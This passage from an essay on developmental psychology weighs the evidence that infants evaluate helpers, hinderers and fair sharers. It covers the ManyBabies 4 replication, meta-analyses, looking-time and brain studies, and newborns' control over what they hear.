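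The preference may also develop later than the first experiments suggested. ManyBabies 4 tested no one older than ten and a half months, and the toddlers who preferred the helper in the ball scenario were over a year old. But the 15-month-olds in Budapest chose at random. A later start would weaken the claim that judgment develops before action, because by age one, infants have been reaching for things for more than half a year and can usually move around the room to get them.

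ManyBabies 4 did not test three-month-olds, the infants whose social evaluation was supposed to come before reliable reaching. Its result makes their reported preference less believable, since it would be odd for infants to have the preference at three months and lack it at six, but it does not directly refute the earlier finding.

The remaining possibility is that infants can evaluate helpers but the ManyBabies video did not reveal it. Some people suggested that the events went by too fast. Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, also discusses the change from a live show to a video and the role of the characters' googly eyes. The change to video cannot be the full explanation, because Hamlin found the preference with videos in 2015.

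### Is one video enough?

The psychologist Michael Frank, who works with the ManyBabies network, developed this last explanation in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). Frank calls the project a success and accepts that its result may mean the original finding was wrong. But a thousand infants who watch the same video provide a sample of only one video. If something about the video prevents infants from following the story, testing more infants will only measure that effect more precisely.

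Frank supports the argument with evidence from other large replications. An analysis of several multi-laboratory projects found that results varied little between populations but a great deal between procedures. In the first ManyBabies project, different methods of measuring infants' attention also gave quite different effect sizes. The infants' population seemed to matter less, apart from known influences such as age and native language. The 37 laboratories on five continents tested different populations but held the procedure constant, although procedure tends to affect results most.

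This is a good reason not to treat the failed video in ManyBabies 4 as proof that infants never evaluate helpers, but it equally limits what the original successes show about infants in general. The 2007 hill show was also one set of stimuli, and all the work from Hamlin's laboratory relies on a few stories.

The defence could also be used to excuse any result, because if a show counts as unsuitable whenever infants fail to prefer the helper, no experiment could count against the preference. The ManyBabies team included the leading experts on this experiment, who modelled the video on one that had worked and approved it before they had any data. The same problem arose with the Budapest puppets, whose timing and lid size were suggested as possible causes of the result only after the infants had chosen.

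This defence is testable only if its supporters say in advance which feature of the show matters and what will happen when researchers change it. To test whether speed is the problem, a laboratory could randomly assign infants to watch the ManyBabies video or a slower version. If speed is the problem, infants who watch the slower version should choose the helper well over half the time, and more often than infants who watch the original. If both groups choose the helper only about half the time, speed was not the problem, and supporters should not be free to switch their explanation to another feature, such as the colour of the hill.

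Besides recording which character infants reach for, researchers would also need a separate way to tell whether they followed the story. They might use eye movements, such as the glances from climber to hilltop that Tan and Hamlin linked to a preference for the helper. If infants watching the ManyBabies video rarely look ahead in this way, the video is probably too hard to follow. If they look ahead as often as other infants but still choose at random, they have understood what the climber wants and do not care who helped it.

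A broader test would sample shows as well as infants. Twenty teams could each make their own show of helping and hindering, without knowing the other teams' results, and test 50 infants with it. If infants have no preference, the rates of helper choice should cluster around 50%, with most falling between 36% and 64% by chance. If infants have a preference that only some shows bring out, the average should be above 50% and the rates should vary more than chance would produce. Frank's argument would then be right, and researchers could compare the successful shows with the others to find out what infants need to see.

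Existing data allow a rough version of this comparison for one set of films. Woo and Hamlin tested three groups of 32 infants with the animated hill films that they later gave to the Budapest team. The helper was chosen by 23 infants in the oldest group, 21 of the eight-month-olds and 15 of the ten-month-olds. Adding the 16 of 32 in Budapest gives 75 of 128 infants, or 59%. All four groups saw the same films, so differences between films cannot explain why one group succeeded and another failed. Chance could explain it, because four groups with the same true rate of choosing the helper would vary at least this much about one time in eight. The overall 59% is also weak evidence of a preference, because infants reaching at random would produce a total at least that lopsided about one time in 16.

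*The Study of Early Social Evaluation*, a preprint written in response to the failed replications, defends infant social evaluation by reviewing evidence beyond the hill experiments. This evidence suggests that infants and toddlers evaluate physical harm, the sharing of resources, comforting, imitation and dominance, and that they do so in ways other than reaching for a character. Infants could therefore be capable of social evaluation even if the hill show is a bad test of it. But each of these findings would need to hold up in its own large replication before it could replace the evidence the hill experiments were supposed to provide.

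Even a successful defence of the stimuli would leave a problem for the claim that judgment develops before action. Millidge's argument requires early judgment to be robust, even in unfamiliar situations. If infants prefer helpers only when the pace, the eyes and the staging are just right, and experts cannot predict which shows will work, the preference may appear early but it is not robust.

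## What the pooled studies show

When experiments disagree, psychologists often combine them in a meta-analysis. The analyst looks for every experiment on a question, published or not, and reduces each to a single number, its effect size. For the helper experiments, this is essentially the share of infants who chose the helper. The analyst then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which mostly come from larger samples.

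A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every experiment measures the same true rate and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true rate varies between experiments because the ages, shows and procedures differ, and it estimates the average of those rates. It suits infant research better, but the true rate for any one procedure may be well above or below the average.

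### Two infants in three

Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, pooled 26 studies with 61 effect sizes, 17 of them unpublished. The studies tested 1,244 infants and toddlers aged 4 to 32 months. The "prosocial" character could be one who helped, a puppet that gave back a ball, a person who shared equally or a person who comforted someone. In every study, the child had to reach for one of two characters, or help or reward one.

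On average, 68% chose the prosocial character (95% interval 64% to 72%). The rate was 77% for giving versus taking, 69% for fair versus unfair sharing and 63% for helping versus hindering.

About half of the effect sizes came from Hamlin and her collaborators, who reported an average of 71%, compared with 64% in other researchers' studies. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it became statistically significant when Margoni and Surian left out the fairness studies, which Hamlin's group had not run. Larger samples also gave smaller effects, but this pattern disappeared without two samples, of 54 and 62 infants.

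Margoni and Surian then looked for signs of missing studies. Small experiments give erratic results, so their rates should scatter widely and evenly around the average. In this collection, too few fell below it. A method called trim and fill estimates how many results would restore the balance, adds them and recalculates the average. It added 11, and the average dropped to 64%, with an interval from 60% to 69%. The method assumes that missing studies caused the imbalance. This is a guess, but Margoni and Surian do list three unpublished studies that found no preference for helpers, two of them by Hamlin or her collaborators.

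### Experiments with 16 infants

Of the 61 samples, 24 had exactly 16 infants. If the true rate of choosing the helper is 64%, an average of about ten infants in a sample of 16 will choose the helper. But a statistically significant result requires at least 13 in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, which allows for a preference in either direction. Twelve is too few, because random reaching produces a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time.

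With a true rate of 64%, 13 or more infants choose the helper in only about 12% of experiments, so about seven laboratories in eight would miss a real preference. Experiments that reach 13 average about 84%. If journals published only those, the published rate would be about 20 points too high, even if every laboratory reported its data honestly. Hamlin's 2015 count of 83% is close to that 84%, but the samples in it varied in size, and a stronger true preference would also explain it.

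Some researchers use a one-sided test, which counts only a preference for the helper and requires at least 12 of 16 infants to show it. About 26% of experiments would then pass, and those would show an average rate of 79%. In eight of the 24 samples, exactly 12 infants chose the prosocial character, the minimum needed to pass. Margoni and Surian interpret this as a sign of a "file drawer problem", in which researchers leave failed experiments unpublished. The number of samples at the minimum is suggestive but not conclusive. If the true rate was 71%, about five of the 24 samples would be expected to have exactly 12, and eight or more would have it about one time in nine.

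A laboratory needs about 98 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 64%. Only three of the 61 samples had more than 32 infants.

### The updated estimate

The preprint *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* extends the earlier work to 181 effect sizes from 4,036 infants, the youngest of whom were newborns. It adds studies of which character infants prefer to look at. The pooled rate was again 64%, with an interval from 61% to 68%. The rate was similar across ages, scenarios and types of measure, but studies with larger samples found smaller effects, and results differed between live shows and films.

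The preprint reports no evidence of publication bias, but this is only partly reassuring. Larger effects in smaller samples are what selective publication produces, since a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. They can also have other causes; for instance, large projects may be more likely to use films, which are easier to standardise, and films may work less well on babies.

An earlier analysis, Alvin Tan's *Prosocial evaluation* (2024), gave a lower figure. It grew out of a class assignment and covered 70 papers. (This Tan is not Hamlin's co-author on the eye-tracking study.) For reaching and helping tests alone, Tan calculated a rate of 58% (interval 56% to 61%), and found larger effects with live shows than with films. The 58% is hard to reconcile with the older data. Tan added 55 newer results to the set that had averaged 68%, and if all the results counted equally,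 the newer ones would have to average less than 50%. A confusion of units may explain this, because the same estimate would convert to 65% if it were on the standardised scale that Tan used for looking times.

*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* cites the failed multi-laboratory replication, ManyBabies 4, as a reason for the update, but its abstract does not specify whether those infants are among the 4,036. Including them would have only a modest effect on the average, because a random-effects analysis gives large studies little extra weight when true rates vary widely between studies. If the rates vary as much as Margoni and Surian estimated, a sample of 302 infants gets only about twice the weight of a sample of 16. As one result among 181, ManyBabies 4 would carry about 1% of the weight, and leaving it out would move the average by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the analysts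 had entered each laboratory separately, the project would carry perhaps an eighth of the weight, and the rest of the literature would average about 66%.

### How far apart the figures are

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports percentages precise enough to work out how many infants were in each condition. The 49.34% in the social condition fits 149 of 302 infants, and the 55.85% in the nonsocial condition fits 148 of 265. These add up to the 567 infants in the analysis, and no other nearly even split gives both percentages. For 149 of 302, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 55%, which excludes both 64% and the lower figure of 63% for helping and hindering alone.

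| Analysis | What it covers | Rate for the prosocial character | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margoni and Surian | 61 results, reaching or helping | 68% | 64–72% |
| The same, after trim and fill | 61 results plus 11 estimated | 64% | 60–69% |
| Tan | 117 results, reaching or helping | 58% | 56–61% |
| *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* | 181 results, choosing or looking | 64% | 61–68% |
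| ManyBabies 4, social condition | One video, 302 infants | 49% | 44–55% |

These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the interval from 61% to 68% is for the average over all procedures, and individual procedures vary far more. Given the variation that Margoni and Surian estimated, 95% of such experiments would have true rates between about 43% and 86%, and about one in seven would have a true rate of 55% or less. So even if the pooled average is right, it isn't very surprising that a video produced no preference. A bigger problem is that the video used the scenario that started this literature, in a version that its originator had helped to design.

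### Why they might disagree

Selective reporting could have raised the pooled rate, but it is unlikely to have created the whole effect. If infants reached at random, laboratories would have to run about 26 experiments with 16 infants each to get one in which 12 or more chose the helper, and that many failures would be hard to hide. Selective reporting could easily raise a true average in the high fifties to a published one in the sixties, though, and small decisions, such as testing a few more infants when a result is close, would raise it further. If these practices are the main cause, large experiments that commit to a plan in advance should find rates well below 64%, whatever story they use and whichever laboratory runs them. The effect shrank over the years in Tan's analysis, which fits this explanation, although Tan found that it had levelled off by about 2018.

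Another possible explanation for the gap is that infants respond to some kinds of good behaviour and not others. ManyBabies 4 tested only the hill scenario, while the pooled figure includes giving and sharing. If this explanation is right, a project of the same size using the ball scenario should find a clear preference for the puppet that gives the ball back. The 2018 analysis found a substantial difference between scenarios, but the update found the preference largely stable across them. The pooled rate for helping and hindering scenarios was also 63%, so the mix of scenarios explains very little of the gap unless the hill scenario produces a much weaker preference than other helping scenarios.

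Live performance is the most practical explanation to test. ManyBabies 4 used a video, and Tan's analysis suggests that infants choose the helper more often after live shows. If so, laboratories that randomly assign infants to a live show or a video should find more helper choices in the live group. That result would need a further check, because a puppeteer knows which puppet is the helper and may unintentionally move it more appealingly. The laboratory could film the live performances and show the films to other infants. If these infants also prefer the helper, the preference comes from how the puppeteers performed. If they don't, infants probably need to see the puppets in front of them. Hamlin's success with videos and the Budapest failures with live puppets both count against the live-show explanation.

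If results differ because some laboratories are more skilled than others, experienced teams should find the preference even with the ManyBabies video, and rates should vary more across the 37 laboratories than chance would produce. Anyone can check the second prediction with the project's public data. But laboratories outside Hamlin's group averaged 64% in the 2018 analysis, 15 points above the ManyBabies rate, and the skill of Hamlin's group cannot explain that gap. Hamlin's group has also failed to find the preference in some of its own studies.

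Small samples and selective reporting probably inflated the early rates, and the hill video is probably one of the shows for which infants have little or no preference. If so, the true average across all shows is somewhat below 64% but above 50%. A large test of the ball scenario, both live and on film, would check this better than pooling the same small studies again.

### What a rate of 64% would mean

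Even if the 64% figure is right, it may not be the proportion of infants who "show a preference", as Margoni and Surian describe it. If infants without a preference reach at random, only 28% need to have one to produce that result. At the other extreme, every infant could slightly prefer the helper. Either way, the result is weak support for Millidge's claim that children evaluate robustly.

The rate also does not rise with age. Between 4 and 32 months, children go from their first reaches to walking, talking and using simple tools, but their choices between helpers and hinderers stay about the same. Margoni and Surian infer that neither social experience nor general development in this period shapes the preference. That would fit the precedence claim, since the ability would be in place before most of agency develops. However, the preference is still weak at two and a half, so this test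 may never have shown much of an ability. Margoni and Surian also advise caution about the lack of change with age, because studies of different ages tended to use different tasks.

Pooling also cannot show whether any individual infant is consistent, because most experiments count only one choice from each. A rate of 64% could come from infants who would choose differently the next day. Margoni and Surian leave that question to future studies and cite Nighbor and colleagues, who found that the infants they tested chose inconsistently.

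## Looking-time and brain studies of fairness and character

Infants who fail the hill test might still notice when someone shares unfairly, or form a view of an individual's character by watching that individual in a fight. Researchers have tested this mostly by timing how long infants look, though a few have recorded brain activity. Both methods work with infants too young to reach, so they could detect judgment before infants can do much. But it is hard to tell whether an infant who looks longer is judging anything.

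### Sharing crackers and cookies

In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) showed infants films of a person sharing four crackers, or a jug of milk, between two others. A black screen hid how much each received. The infants then saw a picture of an equal result and one of an unequal result, such as three crackers and one. On average, the 47 infants looked at the unequal result for 10.6 seconds and the equal one for 8.1. When the same food appeared without the people, they looked for 7.1 and 7.4 seconds, so they were not simply drawn to unequal displays.

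The infants were sharply divided, which these averages don't show. Only 21 of the 38 looked longer at the unequal result. Each infant also chose a favourite from two toys, received both, and then heard a stranger ask for one. Eleven of the 12 infants who gave up their favourite had looked longer at the unequal result, while 12 of the 14 who gave the other toy had looked longer at the equal result. The remaining 12 infants gave nothing.

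If infants look longer at outcomes they don't expect, the infants who kept their favourite toy expected unequal sharing. Schmidt and Sommerville suggest that these infants were following the physical events instead. The person in the film spent 15% longer serving the recipient who got more, so an infant who watched only the movement might well expect unequal amounts.

Schmidt and Sommerville conclude that a sense of fairness and a willingness to share develop in parallel, which conflicts with the claim that judgment develops first. But they tested infants at only one age, so their data cannot show the order of development.

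Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012), in *Do Infants Have a Sense of Fairness?*, found that 19-month-olds expected an experimenter to divide two items equally between two individuals. The infants had no such expectation when inanimate objects replaced the individuals, or when the experimenter only lifted covers to show what each individual already had. In a separate test, 21-month-olds expected the experimenter to reward both individuals if both had done a chore, but not if one had worked while the other played. A preference for equal shares cannot explain this distinction, which the toddlers made only when the experimenter could see who had done the work.

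### Four-month-olds and the infants left out

Baillargeon's laboratory later tested much younger infants. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?* (Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon, 2019), each infant watched a live show in which an experimenter brought two cookies to two dancing penguin puppets and either gave them one each or gave both to the same penguin. Over three experiments, 60 nine-month-olds saw versions of this show. They looked for 22.8 seconds after the unequal division and 14.7 seconds after the equal one. The difference disappeared when the penguins stood still like toys, and when the experimenter uncovered cookies that were already in front of the penguins.

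The effect also disappeared when there were four cookies. Infants looked for 17.8 seconds when one penguin got three and the other got one, and for 20.6 seconds when each got two. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues think that nine-month-olds may be unable to keep track of four items, or may notice only whether someone gets nothing. Under either explanation, the expectation appears early but applies in few cases.

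The fourth experiment tested 40 four-month-olds with Elmo puppets. Among infants who saw the puppets move, the ten who watched an unequal division looked for 25.1 seconds, compared with 12.0 seconds for the ten who watched an equal one. These are the youngest infants in these experiments to show evidence of expecting fairness, but the result depends heavily on which infants the researchers excluded.

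The researchers excluded six four-month-olds from the equal-division group for looking too long. Four had stared until the 45-second limit, and two had looked for more than three standard deviations above the group's average, or at least about 25 seconds. The researchers excluded nobody from the unequal-division group for this reason. Adding the six infants back would raise the average for equal division from 12 seconds to between 22 and 24, which would remove most of the difference between the groups. An infant who stares for 45 seconds may have stopped following the scene, so the rule is reasonable, but a result that depends so much on it is weak evidence about four-month-olds. All five nine-month-olds whom the researchers removed as outliers had also seen an equal division.

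Other findings from the first year are mixed. In one study that Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues review, 16-month-olds preferred a fair distributor to an unfair one, but ten-month-olds chose at random. The reviewers attribute the younger infants' result to the number of characters in the show. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) describes more recent experiments in which distributors tried but failed to share. Infants preferred the fair distributor at nine months and even at four months.

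### What infants learn from the people around them

An infant might expect equal sharing because she thinks it is right or because people around her usually share equally. Some of the evidence supports the second explanation. Meristo and Zeidler tested infants aged 12 to 20 months in Sweden and in two Kenyan communities, the Samburu and the Kikuyu. Swedish infants looked longer at unequal sharing, Samburu infants looked longer at equal sharing, and Kikuyu infants looked equally at both. If longer looking shows surprise, the Samburu infants expected unequal sharing.

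Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, describe that comparison and report a related difference within Sweden. They showed 54 toddlers of about 18 months a cartoon mouse handing out four bananas to two monkeys. Thirty-five looked longer at the unequal result. This tendency was stronger among toddlers who went to preschool, though only 12 of the 54 did. Having siblings made no reliable difference.

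These results make it risky to treat looking time as evidence of values. A child who has learned to expect equal snack portions will be surprised by unequal ones, just as she would be if lunch came before breakfast. The results don't rule out an inborn expectation that experience later strengthens or reverses.

### Aggressors, protectors and bystanders

Judging character requires carrying a view of someone from one situation to another. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, tested whether infants do this, with 160 participants aged 12 to 24 months. In their cartoon, a yellow circle chases and hits a blue circle. In one version a red square steps between them, and in another it keeps away and leaves. The infants then watched one of these characters give four strawberries to two newcomers, once equally and once three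 to one.

| Character sharing the strawberries | Looking after equal sharing | Looking after unequal sharing | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | 10.7 s | 16.2 s | Yes |
| Victim | 9.5 s | 13.5 s | Yes |
| Shape that had moved at random | 10.6 s | 14.0 s | No |
| Bystander | 9.9 s | 8.6 s | No |
| Aggressor | 13.4 s | 9.3 s | Yes, in the other direction |

Infants seemed to expect protectors and victims to share fairly and aggressors to share unfairly. In three of the conditions, infants saw the same fight, and only the character who handed out the strawberries differed. So what they had watched beforehand cannot explain why they treated aggressors differently from protectors and victims.

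Zeng and colleagues repeated the two clearest conditions with another 96 infants. Infants again looked longer after a protector shared unequally (11.8 seconds) than after one shared equally (9.1 seconds). The aggressor result did not replicate, as infants looked for 12.0 seconds after unequal sharing and 13.1 after equal sharing, which is not a reliable difference. These infants still responded differently to aggressors and protectors, but they did not seem to expect aggressors to be unfair.

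Infants' reactions to protectors did not differ reliably from their reactions to the shapes that moved at random, which had done nothing good or bad. A more modest interpretation is that infants simply expect everyone to share equally until they see a reason not to. If so, seeing the aggression makes them stop expecting this of the aggressor, but seeing the rescue does not change what they expect of the protector.

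Social experience may matter here too. In the second experiment, infants with both siblings and daycare experience distinguished protectors from aggressors, and infants with neither did not. Age made no difference. These analyses were exploratory, and both groups were small.

### A kind character or a close relationship

An infant who expects a helper to help again may have judged the helper's character to be kind, or may think only that the helper is fond of that particular recipient, which requires no view about whether the helper is good.

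In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these with four experiments, each on 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months. In the first, a yellow ball struggled to push a boulder uphill, and one character helped while another pushed it back. Later, a wall blocked the ball's path. Infants looked longer when the former hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds) than when the former helper did (17.2 seconds), so they seemed to expect the helper to help again.

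The second experiment was the same except that the wall blocked a newcomer. If infants had judged the helper to be kind, they should have expected it to help the newcomer too. They looked for 19.6 seconds when the former helper moved the wall and 19.4 seconds when the former hinderer did. The results of the two experiments differed reliably, so infants' expectations depended on who needed help.

In the third experiment, the helper could help either the old recipient or a new one, and infants showed no expectation about which it would choose. This is hard to explain on the relationship account, because infants should expect the helper to favor a friend over a stranger. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants were curious about either choice, since the helper might care even more about the newcomer.

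The fourth experiment tested this idea. A helper assisted three characters equally often, but chose the second over the first and the third over the second. It then had to choose between the first and the third, whom the infants had never seen together. The infants looked for 8.7 seconds when it chose the first and 7.4 seconds when it chose the third. To expect the helper to choose the third, they had to combine its two earlier choices into a ranking. Knowing that the helper was kind would not have told them whom it would choose.

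Zeng's infants did change their expectations about how an aggressor would treat strangers, which a relationship with the victim does not easily explain. The two studies used different acts, and Pepe and colleagues acknowledge that harm may suggest a bad character more strongly than blocking a goal does. They also propose that infants assume that anyone handing out food is a leader or caregiver, and do not expect a troublemaker to be one. An experiment could test these explanations by showing infants the fight and then either the aggressor or the protector moving a wall for a stranger. Infants should look longer when the aggressor helps if they judge character from harm, but equally long at both if their expectation concerns only the role of food-giver.

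Pepe and colleagues also point out that infants of this age understand help well enough to predict more of it. Infants who did not reach for helpers in some experiments may therefore have understood who helped whom without preferring the helper.

### One act out of character

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested how much inconsistency infants can tolerate when evaluating others. Infants watched videos of the ball scenario at home over Zoom. A bear lost its ball, and two rabbits played the helper and the hinderer. The rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?"

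In the first experiment, each rabbit behaved the same way four times. Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helper. If infants had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 28,000 experiments. The experimenter did not know which rabbit was which, parents were told to look away, and every infant in a given condition saw exactly the same actions. The researchers excluded only eight of the 32 infants they tested. This is good evidence that infants can prefer a helper in a film, even though the ManyBabies 4 video of the hill scenario produced no preference.

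In the other two experiments, one rabbit always helped or always hindered, and the other did the opposite in four shows out of five, so the difference between them was still large. For example, one rabbit might take the ball every time, while the other returned it four times and took it once.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Looking at the more helpful rabbit | Looking at the less helpful rabbit | Infants who looked more at the more helpful rabbit |
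|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both consistent | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 22 of 24 |
| 2 | One rabbit's last act out of character | 12.0 s | 9.6 s | 27 of 48 |
| 3 | One rabbit's first act out of character | 8.8 s | 8.0 s | 35 of 69 |

The second experiment gave mixed results. The analysis that the researchers had planned in advance found a statistically significant difference in how many seconds infants looked at each rabbit (p = 0.03). The researchers later realised that this analysis treated looking at the two rabbits as independent, although an infant who is looking at one cannot be looking at the other. When they calculated each infant's share of looking instead, the more helpful rabbit got 54%, which was not reliably above half. In the third experiment, it got 52%, and no analysis found a preference.

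Even the positive result may not mean that infants weighed up good and bad acts. They could have ignored the inconsistent rabbit and looked towards a rabbit that always helped, or away from one that always hindered. Their looking did not increase reliably when the inconsistent rabbit changed its behaviour in its last act, so they may have missed the change and seen that rabbit as consistent too.

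The experiments also differed in the order of the shows. The first alternated between the rabbits, while the other two showed all of one rabbit's acts before any of the other's. Woo and colleagues made this change so the task would be easier to remember, but they did not test two consistent rabbits in the new order. Part of the decline could therefore come from the change in order.

Woo and colleagues consider whether infants "may just not be very good at social evaluation", so that any complication disrupts a weak ability. But they cite studies in which infants seem to take account of what characters intend or know. Infants may therefore have particular trouble with characters who behave inconsistently. This trouble seems to persist, because in another study they describe, four-year-olds did not distinguish inconsistent characters from consistently good or bad ones, and only older children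 did so reliably.

These results count against the word "robustly" in Millidge's claim, which covers situations new to the child. Nearly everyone a child knows is sometimes kind and sometimes not. If one inconsistent act in five is enough to disrupt an infant's evaluation, she is best at evaluating consistent characters, whom she rarely meets. Adults also find mixed characters difficult, but they can usually tell that someone who helps four times out of five is more helpful than someone who never does.

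### Newborns and brain recordings

*Early markers of atypical socio-moral development* (Geraci et al., 2025) reports evidence from the youngest infants yet. Five-day-old newborns paid more attention to a character approaching another than to one avoiding it, and more to helping than to hindering. At that age, infants have had almost no time to learn about kindness and cannot yet do much for themselves. If they were evaluating the characters, this would be the strongest support for the claim that the ability to judge develops before the ability to act.

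But helping and hindering involve different movements, and newborns prefer some movements to others. *Early markers of atypical socio-moral development* cites evidence that they prefer to watch objects moving towards or away from their own bodies rather than past them. It also describes an experiment in which eight-month-olds looked longer at a character that approached another than at one that pushed it away, while four-month-olds had no preference. If newborns already value friendly approach, it is odd that four-month-olds seem not to. Differences between the displays may explain this, but it could also be that the newborns were responding to movement.

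Brain recordings might help because they let researchers measure more than where an infant looks. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Averaging the recordings over many repetitions of an event produces a wave with distinct peaks and troughs. In infants, researchers associate one of these, the P400, with processing social information and another, the Nc, with attention. In earlier recordings with the hill scenario, infants' responses to helpers and hinderers differed in measures of social processing and motivation, but not attention.

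In 2025, researchers used the same method with the box scenario. The P400 was larger when infants saw hinderers than when they saw helpers, but the Nc did not differ, which is evidence against the idea that one character is simply more eye-catching. They found no sign that helpful and unhelpful acts made infants more inclined to approach or withdraw.

That null result matters because approach and withdrawal are the closest of these measures to liking and disliking. A P400 difference shows that the infant's brain responds differently to hinderers and helpers, perhaps because she is working out what each is doing, which she could do without favouring either. The part of the earlier finding that most resembled evaluation was not found again with a new story, though a single null result cannot establish that infants are indifferent.

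### What a long look means

Researchers have interpreted longer looking in at least four ways in these studies. They have taken it to mean that infants were surprised by unequal sharing, liked the helpful rabbit, were keeping an eye on an unfair distributor, or expected a person to act next. Novelty and confusion could also hold an infant's attention.

Each interpretation is plausible in its own setting, but choosing one after seeing the results is a problem. For example, ten-month-olds looked longer when a newcomer rewarded an unfair distributor than when it rewarded a fair one, and they also looked longer when it punished the unfair distributor. The first result alone seems to show that infants expected fair behaviour to earn rewards, but the second does not fit that explanation. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suggest that infants had no expectation about the newcomer and were keeping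 watch on the unfair character.

They give a similar explanation for 15-month-olds who looked at photographs of a fair and an unfair woman while a voice gave praise or blame. The infants looked longer at the unfair woman when they heard praise, and equally at both when they heard blame. Perhaps infants look longer at a mismatch and also at anyone unfair. Both tendencies would then draw them to the unfair woman during praise, while during blame the mismatch would draw them to the fair woman and the two tendencies would cancel out. This could be true, but an account with two adjustable tendencies could fit almost any pattern. To test it, researchers would have to measure infants' wariness of the unfair woman separately and use that to predict how long they look at each woman.

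Markus Paulus's general objection is that nobody knows in advance which feature of a scene a baby will attend to. This is especially a problem for scenes of sharing, which differ in the size of the piles, the number of movements and how often the distributor approaches each recipient. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon defend the method. Surian and colleagues answer such objections by pointing to control conditions that keep the visible features but remove the one that should matter. In one control, the recipients are inanimate penguins, which can have unequal piles of cookies but cannot be treated unfairly. If infants stop looking longer at the unequal piles in that condition, the inequality in the piles cannot have caused their longer looking in the original scene.

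The defenders also point out that toddlers choose, help and reward fair characters more often than unfair ones, so looking time is not the only evidence. These are good answers to the objection that infants respond only to how a scene looks, at least for the experiments with close controls.

Looking-time and brain studies are a weak answer to the objection that surprise is not disapproval. Surian and colleagues acknowledge that a judgment of fairness carries a sense of obligation that expectations and preferences may lack, and that this sense is very hard to test for in infants. The strongest evidence for disapproval would come from infants who expect equal sharing and also avoid whoever shares unequally. There is some evidence that infants do both by the middle of the second year. Before the first birthday, looking-time results are more consistent than results from studies of whom infants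 choose.

### A looking-time result on retest

Even if researchers agreed on what a long look means, they would still need to know whether such results can be replicated. A retest of a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues gives a useful indication. The researchers reported that infants of eight and a half to ten months use saliva sharing as a sign of a close relationship. Infants saw one woman share an orange slice with a puppet, mouth to mouth, and another woman roll a ball back and forth with it. When the puppet started to cry, 16 of 20 infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, as if they expected her to comfort it.

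In *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025) showed the original videos to 50 infants of the same age. They tracked the infants' eyes in a laboratory, whereas the original team had tested infants online. The journal agreed to publish the study before seeing its results. Of the 50 infants, 29 looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, which was not significantly more than chance.

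The result for total looking time replicated better. Infants spent 59% of their time looking at the woman who had shared the orange, compared with 67% in the original study. They showed no preference when both women played peekaboo, so they did not simply prefer her regardless of what she did. The effect was about half its original size (0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.95), though the difference between the two studies could be due to chance. Ciftci and colleagues recommend total looking time over first look because it measures many moments of attention instead of one.

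The retest supports the result more than the interpretation, because an effect can be repeatable even when researchers have misidentified its cause. Ciftci and colleagues point out that the videos never show saliva, and that infants may have responded to one character feeding another. Nobody had tested how infants would respond if the woman fed the puppet without putting the orange in her own mouth.

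Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues reported an average effect of 1.34 standard deviations across their four fairness experiments with penguins and Elmos. If the true effect were half that, an experiment with ten infants in each group would detect it about three times in ten, and four such experiments would all detect it less than one time in 100. Either infants react exceptionally strongly to unfair sharing, or the exclusion of long lookers and other features of these experiments made the reaction look stronger than it is. In the pooled analysis by Kunin and colleagues, the average effect of unexpected physical events and inefficient actions was 0.29. Effects from different designs are not exactly comparable, but for 1.34 to be accurate, infants would have to find an unfair share of cookies far more surprising than an object that fails to fall.

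## What young children want and what they can bring about

Taken literally, the precedence claim is about a child's own wants, but the infants in the puppet and cookie experiments were watching how strangers treated one another. A test of the literal claim has to compare the ages at which children can tell what they want with the ages at which they gain control over outcomes.

### Control in the first three months

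Newborns can already influence what they hear. In 1980, the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns a pacifier that played a recording of either their own mother or another woman reading aloud, depending on how they sucked. The infants changed their sucking to hear their mother. None had spent more than 12 hours with her since birth, so they must have learned her voice in the womb. *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* (Moon, Zernzach and Kuhl, 2015) describes several later experiments that confirmed the preference. Newborns also suck more to hear their mother's native language, or a rhyme that she read aloud during pregnancy, even when another woman reads it.

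Moon and colleagues let 36 newborns suck to hear the single word "baby", spoken by their mother in some minutes and by a stranger in others. The infants sucked 28.7 times a minute for their mother's voice and 27.0 times for the stranger's, which is not a reliable difference. Earlier brain recordings had shown that newborns can recognise their mother from a sample this short. Moon and colleagues therefore think that the infants knew the voice, but that one repeated word did not motivate them enough to suck faster.

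These experiments cannot show that either ability comes first, because an infant shows her preference by controlling what happens. When she doesn't change her sucking, the researcher cannot easily tell whether she has no preference or is unable to act on it.

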